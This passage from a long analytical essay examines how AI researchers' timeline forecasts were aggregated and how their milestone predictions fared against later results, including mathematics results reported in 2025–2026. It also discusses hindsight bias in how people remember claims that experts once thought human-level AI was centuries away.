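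There is good evidence that progress did speed up. In 2016, 67% of respondents said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, and 10% said the first half. Hanson's list shows a similar change. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* says in its summary that only one person had observed acceleration, but its table shows four. Three of the four answered in 2015 or 2016, and all three said the acceleration had come only in the previous few years.

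Even modest acceleration greatly shortens the estimate. If a field covers 5% of the distance in its first twenty years and doubles its pace every twenty years after that, it arrives in fewer than 70 more years, rather than the 380 it would need at a constant pace. But if the progress of the early 2010s was a temporary burst, the veterans' longer average would be the better guide. The two groups also worked on different things. Hanson asked about older subfields, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which were missing from a survey of machine-learning authors. If human-level AI needed progress in those as well, the 2016 respondents' figures would be too optimistic.

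### From three numbers to one date

The headline dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys are the analysts' calculations, not any respondent's answer. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the 2023 answers, found problems with the first step. The team used gamma distribution curves, which can pass through any two points but not always three. In one example, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But these errors hardly affected the combined forecast, and neither did replacing the curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points.

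The second step matters more, because simply averaging the years that people named would let a few enormous answers dominate the result. For HLMI in 2023, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years and the ordinary average was 1,310 years. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the average was about 784,000 years. Someone could accurately report that the average AI researcher in 2023 put HLMI more than a thousand years away, though the claim would be absurd.

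The FAOL average is so high because the team replaced the answer "never" with 100 million years. About 875 people named years for HLMI, so a single "never" would have added more than 100,000 years to the average. The average for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, so none of them answered "never". The same calculation suggests that about four people answered "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI, and about three of the roughly 390 who named years for FAOL did for a 50% chance. These shares are far below the 25% in Etzioni's poll about superintelligence, but the form asked for a number of years, which may have discouraged people from writing "never".

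Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, but it lets a skeptical minority delay the date at which the forecast reaches a high probability, as happened with the 2022 survey's 90% date of 2288. Adamczewski instead used the median probability, which reaches 80% once half the respondents give 80% or higher. He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, weighting the two questions equally. These choices made a large difference to his results for the 2023 survey.

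| Answers used | Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only | Average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only | Average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled | Median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date depends mostly on which question the analyst uses. Switching from averages to medians barely changes it for either question, and pooling the questions gives a date between the two. The 80% date depends heavily on the method. The pooled 80% date is seven years earlier than the one for HLMI alone, even though pooling adds the much later FAOL answers, because the pooled analysis uses medians instead of averages. The year 2843 mainly reflects a minority who thought full automation very unlikely, and whose curves the analysts had to extend for hundreds of years, so it supports the centuries account less than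 it appears to.

Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that medians are. Pooling prevents people from picking whichever date suits their argument. But 2073 combines very different answers to two questions, and it would change if the analyst weighted the questions differently. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree.

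He recommends reporting the range of opinion as well as a date. In the pooled 2023 answers, the middle half of respondents put the chance that all tasks or jobs would be automated by 2103 at between 25% and 100%. A quarter put it at 25% or less, even after the release of ChatGPT. Many of them could fairly have said that such automation was probably more than a lifetime away.

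## Whether experts misjudged the pace of progress

People who say that experts once put AI centuries away usually conclude that experts always underestimate the pace of progress. Nobody can check the surveys' dates for human-level AI yet, because most are still decades off. But Grace's surveys of machine-learning researchers also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and many of the dates predicted for those have passed.

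### Scott Alexander's grading

For his 2023 article in Asterisk, Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with what AI had achieved by June 2023. He used the median year by which each group saw a 50% chance of reaching a milestone, and three judges helped decide which milestones AI had reached. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the 2016 group expected, and six had come later or were overdue.

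The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than it expected and none came later. Eight of the nine came before the date by which the group saw even a 10% chance, which Alexander describes as falling outside its 90% confidence interval. (The range between a 10% date and a 90% date is really an 80% interval.)

AI had already reached three of the nine milestones when the survey went out. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to play that well in 2027. They also expected two achievements from 2021 to happen in 2025. Grace had kept these questions so that the two surveys would match, and Alexander considered whether respondents had assumed they were misreading questions about things AI had already done. That explanation doesn't apply to the five other milestones that ChatGPT reached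 about three months after the survey closed, which respondents had put four to ten years away.

Alexander's explanation is that people give the number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, regardless of the current year. In 2016, respondents said tasks that sounded moderately hard were five to ten years away, which turned out to be about right. They did the same in 2022, when many of those tasks were months away or already done.

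No milestone could have been late by June 2023, because the earliest date the 2022 group gave for any of them was 2024. The lack of late milestones is therefore weaker evidence against the group than it seems. The group did make mistakes about things that had already happened, but a fair count of early and late milestones will be possible only after more of its dates have passed.

The even score for 2016 is also less reliable than it looks. In Alexander's table for that year, three milestones arrived after their predicted dates and five more were overdue, so eight were late, not six. He also counts transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as achieved in that table, but marks both as unmet in his table for 2022. Counting both as unmet in both tables would reduce the early arrivals for 2016 from six to four, while counting them as met would raise the number for 2022 from nine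 to eleven.

A bigger problem is that Alexander's dates match the answers of people who were asked to name years, while people who were asked for probabilities tended to give later dates. He calls the 2016 group's forecast of 2023 for the school essay, his favorite example, "exactly right". He credits all 352 experts with that forecast, but only 42 people answered the question, and only about half of them named years. Grace and colleagues combined both kinds of answers and published a forecast of 2026, so by that measure AI was three years early.

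In the same comparison using the published dates, at least eight milestones arrived early and four are overdue. The 2016 researchers' forecasts therefore look either well calibrated or somewhat too slow, depending on how the question was asked.

### Disputes over individual milestones

Levermore (2023) had reached a similar verdict three months before Alexander in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine milestones by then, and he judged that ten had happened. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25.

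Alexander questioned several of the grades in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Scoring forecasts*, and Levermore changed two of them. The respondents' revised score was 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). This is decent evidence that their forecasts were neither much too slow nor much too fast overall.

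The score is sensitive to how single milestones are graded, though. Levermore had marked the essay milestone as unmet because he couldn't find a publicly reported case of a fully AI-written school essay getting high marks. One teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. When a commenter produced a better example from a newer chatbot, Levermore calculated that accepting it would worsen the respondents' score to 0.24, hardly better than giving every milestone a 50% chance.

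Other disagreements came from the wording of the milestones. DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players at the strategy game StarCraft 2, but the milestone required beating the best. Levermore first counted this milestone as met, then withdrew it. The milestone for writing a simple sorting program in Python allowed the system only a description of a sorted list and some examples. Language models had been trained on plenty of sorting programs, and one of the survey's organizers thought this disqualified them. *Atari early* treats one of the video-game milestones as met ahead of schedule, but Alexander's table marks it as unmet.

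The surveys also asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Graders can only see what labs have done and announced. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues instead asked when milestones would be achieved and made public, which is easier to check. The difference matters most for Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. The 2016 respondents were 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at it by 2023, but it hadn't. Researchers hold a contest for Angry Birds programs, and the survey was cited on the contest's website as pressure to do better. Still, Levermore thought AI fell short mainly because no lab had seriously tried. If that is right, the forecast of feasibility may have been correct.

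Despite these disputes, Levermore found that AI had clearly moved faster than the respondents expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. The 2016 group had some idea of the order in which AI would reach the milestones, because randomly swapping its dates among them made its original Brier score much worse (0.31 instead of 0.19). Alexander found almost no such skill in the 2022 group, whose predicted order had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

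### The longest forecasts, as of December 2026

Of the 32 dates Alexander used for 2016, 28 fell in 2026 or earlier. The other four were for deciphering an unknown language from a single translated document (2036), writing a *New York Times* bestseller (2046), matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition (2051) and proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals (2066). AI has since reached the Putnam standard and has proved research theorems at a rate the 2016 respondents did not expect for decades.

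The Putnam is a six-hour exam for North American undergraduates, with 12 problems worth 10 points each. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, when the best human score was 90. The model took the exam long after the students did and used a great deal of computing power. For each problem, it began with 64 attempted proofs, checked each one 64 times, and kept revising the best for up to 16 rounds.

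The next exam, on December 6, 2025, was a stricter test. The company Axiom received the problems from an official proctor as each half began. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), its system solved eight of the 12 problems within the exam time and the other four later, writing the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Eight solutions would be worth about 80 points. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) gives the top human score as 110, and the median was 2. The survey's milestone has no time limit, so 2025 is a reasonable date for it, about 25 years ahead of the 2016 forecast. The 2022 respondents, who did badly on Alexander's scorecard, had forecast 2027.

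The theorem milestone is harder to grade because its full wording is so demanding. AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish today, and must also come up with the theorems. Three developments in 2026 bear on it:

- First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours on ten problems in October, with no human help. The best system solved nine, and every problem was solved by at least one. In the previous round, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the best model had solved six or seven.
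- The same month, OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to problems from many areas of mathematics, as reported by Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*.
- In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reported that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that more than 175,000 modules of the Lean version had passed formal checks.

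The word "routinely" now seems fair, and First Proof's systems worked autonomously. But people chose First Proof's problems, and the Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, so neither shows AI deciding which theorems are worth proving. A strict grader could therefore withhold the milestone, but would still have to concede that the proving came about 40 years earlier than predicted.

Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics made after ChatGPT's release were also far too slow. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 22 years to prove journal-quality theorems and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge announced the proof of one of those seven, the Riemann hypothesis, three years after the survey.

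The table shows the 2016 and 2022 dates for six milestones. The 2016 dates come from respondents who named years, and the 2022 dates come from the published forecast that combines both question formats.

| Milestone | 2016, years only | 2016, combined | 2022 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2050 | 2027 | Met in 2025 |
| Prove theorems for top journals | 2066 | About 2060 | 2037 | Proofs in 2026; choice of theorems disputable |
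| Write a bestselling novel | 2046 | 2049 | 2032 | Unmet in June 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 2021 | 2022 | 2027 | Unmet in June 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2019 | 2024 | Unmet in June 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2028 | 2032 | Unmet in June 2023 |

By June 2023, the laundry and Angry Birds tasks were past their forecast dates and still not done. The 2016 forecasts for both were therefore too optimistic, unless a lab could have done the tasks in time but did not try. Alexander's summary overstated the difficulty of the laundry task. He wrote "as well as the best humans", but the survey asked only for the quality and speed of the median clothing-store employee. The race and the novel had not reached their forecast dates when he graded them.

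An AI-written bestseller would also be an odd milestone to grade. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* points out that the first time AI does something may be a fluke or the result of loose criteria. Its example is a book by a simple program called Racter, which attracted interest only because a computer had written it. An AI novel could become a bestseller for the same reason.

The two mathematics forecasts were wrong by a quarter of a century or more, but they don't prove that long-range forecasts are usually too slow. In 2026, a forecast for 2051 can be shown to be wrong only if the event has already happened. If another task that experts expected in 2051 takes until 2120, it will be decades before anyone knows the forecast was wrong.

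### Forecasts made since 2022

More recent forecasts avoid some of these problems because they concern specific tests and can be checked within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on various risks made predictions. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The median answer was 2030 among the experts and 2035 among the superforecasters.

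AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that its model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Experts and superforecasters had both expected this to happen later, and the superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting record on other subjects, were off by twice as much as the experts.

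The tournament's participants also underestimated progress on three standard AI tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that an earlier group had underestimated progress on two of these tests so badly that the true scores fell in the far tail of its predictions.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

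The apparent error of about five years comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The earlier leading models had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two to the number AI models had solved collectively. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, but it amounted to two problems, and on a test this small, solving three more was enough to make it look five years off.

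In April and May 2026 the panel predicted time horizons, a measure used by the evaluator METR. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

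The best results came from people who already expected very fast progress. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited forecasts for 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyze the results, describes them as mostly junior. Half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for five tests were about right overall:

| Test | What it measures | Median forecast | Result |
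|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey participants had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, about two-thirds of the participants made their predictions after the announcement. Still, a rise from 24% to 40% in a year was not an obvious guess, and their forecast was nearly exact.

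The forecasters did worse on questions about the world outside the tests. Although they were enthusiastic about AI, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion, even at the high end of the growth rates they assumed.

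### Forecasts that were too optimistic

The same group expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. It also overestimated AI performance on SWE-Bench Verified by seven points, partly because participants expected labs to train their models specifically for that test.

The most famous forecast to predict progress too early is Geoffrey Hinton's. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton was talking about reading scans, which is one task within the job, but he drew a conclusion about the whole occupation. Most respondents to Grace's surveys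 avoided this mistake, since they predicted that occupations would be automated much later than tasks.

Driverless cars missed a series of predicted dates. In October 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and none did. Musk was selling the cars, so his prediction is weak evidence of what researchers thought. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person by 2027. That date is still a few weeks away.

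These examples refute the claim that experts always underestimate progress. They also fit Levermore's pattern. Experts have tended to underestimate progress on tasks that produce text, code or proofs, where models can be trained on huge amounts of data and, in mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. They have tended to overestimate progress when a machine has to handle physical objects or when success depends on institutions and the public changing what they do. AI company revenue is an exception, since it depends on customers but still grew much faster than people expected.

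### From milestones to human-level AI

Human-level AI (HLMI) covers every task, so its date depends on the last task to be automated, and errors on individual tasks can't simply be applied to the HLMI forecast. Researchers could be 40 years too late on theorems and still be right about HLMI if robots take until 2061 to match human hands. On that view, the overdue laundry forecast is more relevant to HLMI than the Riemann hypothesis.

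The 2016 answers were too inconsistent for a simple correction. Respondents who named years expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) ten years before AI that could prove journal-quality theorems, even though HLMI would include that ability. Apparently they hadn't derived their HLMI date from their dates for its parts, so an error in one of those dates doesn't change the HLMI date in any predictable way.

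Very little of the HLMI forecast itself can be checked. The 2016 group gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and it didn't arrive. That outcome fits a 1% forecast just as well, and a 30% forecast nearly as well.

The AI Digest survey is a more direct test of whether good short-term forecasters should be trusted about HLMI. Participants' predictions of AI test scores were about right, and their median date for HLMI was 2030. AI Futures Project notes that these results would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. But participants who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI explains that two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about HLMI if one thinks the tests capture most of what matters and the other thinks they leave out the hard part. Levermore likewise found no evidence either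 way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades.

The mathematics errors show that the experts had a poor sense of which intellectual work would be difficult for machines. In 2016, machine-learning researchers thought proving theorems was the hardest of 32 tasks, including the physical ones, and ten years later AI was doing it. Any date they gave for human-level AI must have depended partly on their sense of what would be difficult. This matters more for definitions that leave out physical work, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's does, than for HLMI, which also includes physical tasks such as folding laundry.

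## Whether people remember past forecasts correctly

Few people look up old forecasts before talking about them. They rely on memory or on someone else's retelling. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that after people learn that something happened, they tend to believe that they and others had expected it more than they really had. This bias should make past experts seem more farsighted about AI than they were, but the story that they thought advanced AI was centuries away makes them seem less farsighted.

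### Experiments on hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the feeling of having "known it all along". Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe three parts, which can occur in any combination: people misremember what they predicted, come to see the event as having been more likely, and overrate their own ability to predict.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a classic 1975 paper, describes three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as true. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so three of them read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts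 in the passage.

Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who read that the British had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

An increase like this isn't necessarily a mistake, because the result of a war is some evidence of how strong the two sides were. So in the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for the ending they were told were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who hadn't been told.

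The third experiment is the most relevant to AI forecasts because it was about other people's opinions. Fischhoff asked 94 students, only some of whom knew the ending, to guess how students elsewhere who didn't know it had answered. Those who knew the ending thought the stated outcome had seemed likelier to other people, and their guesses for it were 8.7 points higher than those of the students who didn't know.

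Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication from 2021 with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. It also lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025. The exact size of Fischhoff's effect is uncertain, but the evidence for hindsight bias doesn't depend on this one design.

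In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested people's memories of their own forecasts. In early 1972, before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, students in Israel estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked about 120 of the students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

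For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% two weeks after the forecast and 84% three to six months after. Based on a line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance and believed it had happened would remember giving it about 61%.

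For events that students believed hadn't happened, the bias was much weaker. Only 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance. One group of 41 students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that the trips were known for producing less than observers had hoped, and that students may have remembered being surprised.

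Professionals make the same mistake. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which describes the Nixon experiment, comments that analysts rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by the events they follow. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, typically asking them to divide ten points among three outcomes to show how likely they thought each was. *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's New Yorker review of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that experts routinely claimed to have given the actual outcome a higher chance than they had. Some became defensive when Tetlock's team pointed this out.

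Some experts were better than others at remembering their forecasts and learning from them. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes were less prone to hindsight bias. When a result surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount required by probability theory, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

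### Hinton's and Bengio's recollections

In these experiments, people remembered forecasts as closer to what they believed had happened. If the same happened with AI, people impressed by today's systems would remember experts as having predicted earlier dates for those systems than they actually did.

Machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people, so hindsight bias may not apply to human-level AI in the usual way. In the Nixon study, though, the bias depended on what each student believed had happened, and the students often disagreed about that. People also disagree about whether today's AI already counts as human-level, and those who think it does should be the most likely to remember having expected it.

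Geoffrey Hinton's recollection is one of the few that can be compared with an earlier statement. When he left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. In 2015, Khatchadourian had quoted his estimate as "No sooner than 2070", which was at least 55 years away. Hinton didn't remember predicting centuries, and the horizon he remembered was slightly shorter than the one on record, which is consistent with hindsight bias. The difference may not be a memory error, since "or even longer" covers 55 years and he could have changed his mind between 2015 and 2022.

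Kurzweil misremembered the 2006 Dartmouth conference in the same direction, describing the audience as more optimistic than its votes showed. There is no vote count to check his story about Stanford against.

Yoshua Bengio's recollection that human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away" is harder to assess. He was describing his views around the time he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about controlling AI. Confirming the memory would require a dated forecast from before 2022, preferably one with a probability. The range would still have been ordinary for a researcher then, since the 50% date in the 2019 survey was about 40 years away and the 90% date was 100 years away. By those estimates, a listener who remembered only "centuries" would have forgotten the more likely part of the range.

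Bengio had reason to emphasize how far off human-level AI had seemed, because that was part of his explanation for paying little attention to the dangers of his own work. By 2023 he expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. If "decades" means at least 20 years, his old range began about where the new one ended. But he also wrote that ChatGPT's mastery of language was "completely unexpected, for me and many others", and that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking.

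### What counted as a long timeline

Helen Toner's account of the old debate is more moderate than the story that experts thought advanced AI was centuries away, and it fits the surveys better. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, published on April 1, 2025, she recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. "Long" meant more than about 30 years, so the typical researcher in the 2016 survey, who gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, had a long timeline.

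Toner's claim that it was bold to suggest human-level AI might arrive before 2050 fits the surveys less well. She cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. But that same year, the machine-learning authors' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. HLMI may be harder to achieve than the AI described in the post, which would make the post's claim even less bold.

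Toner may still be right about how people reacted. She was recalling arguments about whether to prepare for advanced AI, in which opponents sometimes dismissed the whole subject as "science fiction". Someone could accept that the chance was 10% and still find it absurd to spend money preparing. People in the debate would remember that attitude even though a survey of predicted dates wouldn't detect it.

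The meaning of "long" has since changed. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which cites Toner's essay, gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work, a narrower milestone than HLMI, is 2045, 20 years away. In the debate Toner remembers, 20 years was at the far end of "short".

### Whether the public said centuries

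Scott Alexander suggests in Asterisk that the public, rather than the experts, may have thought human-level AI was centuries away. He compares forecasts from 2020, which ranged from the late 2030s on the forecasting website Metaculus to the 2060s in Grace's surveys. He writes that all of them were much earlier than the popular mood, which was that "it would never happen, or might take centuries". If he is right, people who now say "the experts said centuries" may be remembering popular opinion.

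But Alexander cites no poll, and the polls from those years suggest the opposite. The news readers in Walsh's 2017 survey gave a median date 22 years earlier than the AI experts did, though these readers were probably more interested in AI than most people. A 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe avoided that problem by questioning a broad sample of 2,000 American adults. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that, by 2028, machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person.

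People with no opinion often answer "about 50%" when a survey asks for a probability, so many respondents may not have seriously expected such machines by 2028. But it would also be strange for someone who believes that human-level AI is impossible or centuries away to give an answer near 50%.

Alexander could have been describing what people say in conversation, which may differ from what they enter on a form. The computational physicists who laughed and said "not in our lifetimes" in 2025 show that some educated groups hold the attitude he describes. It may have been common among the people he knew, but there is no good evidence that most of the public shared it.

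### Why the story runs the other way

The best-supported explanation for why people remember experts as more skeptical than they were is selective quotation. Journalists favored the most extreme dates, and later writers repeated Andrew Ng's joke about Mars without its hedge. Khatchadourian also observed in 2015 that the people who said AI wasn't a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence", and that headlines were about either doom or a reprieve from it. Readers of that coverage would mostly have seen AI experts dismissing a danger, and could easily have concluded that the experts thought AI was extremely far off, even when the experts gave no date. However, this evidence is only about what readers saw, so it doesn't show what they remembered.

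The group in the Nixon study that erred in the opposite direction did so possibly because its members remembered being surprised. Similarly, media coverage called ChatGPT "shocking" and "breathtaking", and someone who remembers that reaction may infer that experts had thought such a thing was centuries away. But the Nixon result comes from one group of 41 students, and Fischhoff and Beyth offered the surprise explanation only after seeing the data.

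A third possibility is that people exaggerate past forecasts because they compare them with current ones. If 20 years now counts as a long timeline, a forecast of 45 years can sound like a refusal to believe in the technology at all, and people may remember it as "centuries." The meaning of "long" has changed, which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show that the comparison alters anyone's memory.

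People may also exaggerate past forecasts to show how far their own views have moved, or how right they were when others were wrong. Kurzweil has an obvious interest in a story where the experts were off by centuries and he wasn't, but he cited fewer years as he retold it, when a wish to impress should have made the number grow or stay the same. Hinton, who had changed his mind very publicly, might also have been expected to exaggerate, but he remembered his old view as slightly less skeptical than the record shows.

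Hindsight bias could also contribute to the story indirectly, by making the experts' real mistakes look worse. Fischhoff warned that, to an observer who knows the outcome, someone else's misfortune can look like "incompetence, folly, or worse". *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016) gives the example of an earthquake that killed about 300 people in an Italian city. In 2012 a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public, although an appeals court later acquitted the scientists. The first court apparently thought the group should have known more than anyone could have. Similarly, someone who thinks today's AI was inevitable may feel that an expert who said 45 years missed something obvious, and then remember the forecast as more foolish than it was.

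A survey could help separate these explanations by having people guess the median answer that AI researchers gave in 2016. If most people guessed a few decades, "centuries" would be mainly a figure of speech. If most guessed hundreds of years, it would be a false belief, and people could also be asked where they had heard it.

### Comparing forecasts of different things

The centuries story also encourages people to compare one person's old forecast with another person's new one. In 2014 Brooks told readers not to worry about malevolent AI for "the next few hundred years". Forethought quotes an early 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Going from about 300 years to about three looks like a hundredfold change in expert opinion.

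Most of that apparent change comes from comparing two different people. Brooks was an outlier among researchers, and Amodei runs a company that builds and sells the technology. They were also discussing different things. Brooks had malice and dexterity in mind, and a system in a data center needs neither. When Brooks revised his own date for human-level AI, he made it later.

The table compares this pair of forecasts with three others. Horizons are in years.

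| Forecasts compared | Earlier horizon | Later horizon | Times shorter | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks in 2014, Amodei in 2025 | A few hundred | 1 to 5 | About 100 | Very little |
| Bengio's recollection, his 2023 estimate | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 | No clear figure | The person and the target |
| A "long" timeline before ChatGPT, Erdil's in 2025 | Over 30 | 20 | At least 1.5 | Only the label |
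| HLMI surveys in 2022 and 2023 | About 38 | 24 | 1.6 | The question and the kind of respondent |

Only the last row compares answers to the same question from similar groups of researchers. The combined forecast in that survey fell by more than a third in a year, which is a big change but far smaller than a hundredfold one. Bengio's forecast probably changed more than the survey's did, but even if his best guess had fallen from 100 years to 12, it would have become only about eight times shorter.

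Misremembering a forecast also changes what people learn from it. Fischhoff and Beyth imagined someone who gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having said 50%. That person resolves to prepare for anything with a 50% chance, when they needed to learn that things they consider fairly unlikely often happen. They are then unprepared again when the next event they gave a 30% chance happens.

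Even in 2016, the researchers' combined forecast left room for HLMI to arrive decades before its 50% date. Someone who remembers that forecast as centuries rather than decades will instead conclude that experts saw no chance of AI soon, and that their timelines are about a hundred times too long. Dividing the 2023 survey's 24 years by a hundred to correct for this would have given about three months.

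## How and why expert forecasts moved after 2022

In the summer of 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2060. In the October 2023 survey, the date was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and its effect on experts' views probably explains most of the shift, but several other things also changed. Other forecasts that people cite for the same shift come from different groups, some of which contain few AI researchers.

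### The 2023 survey

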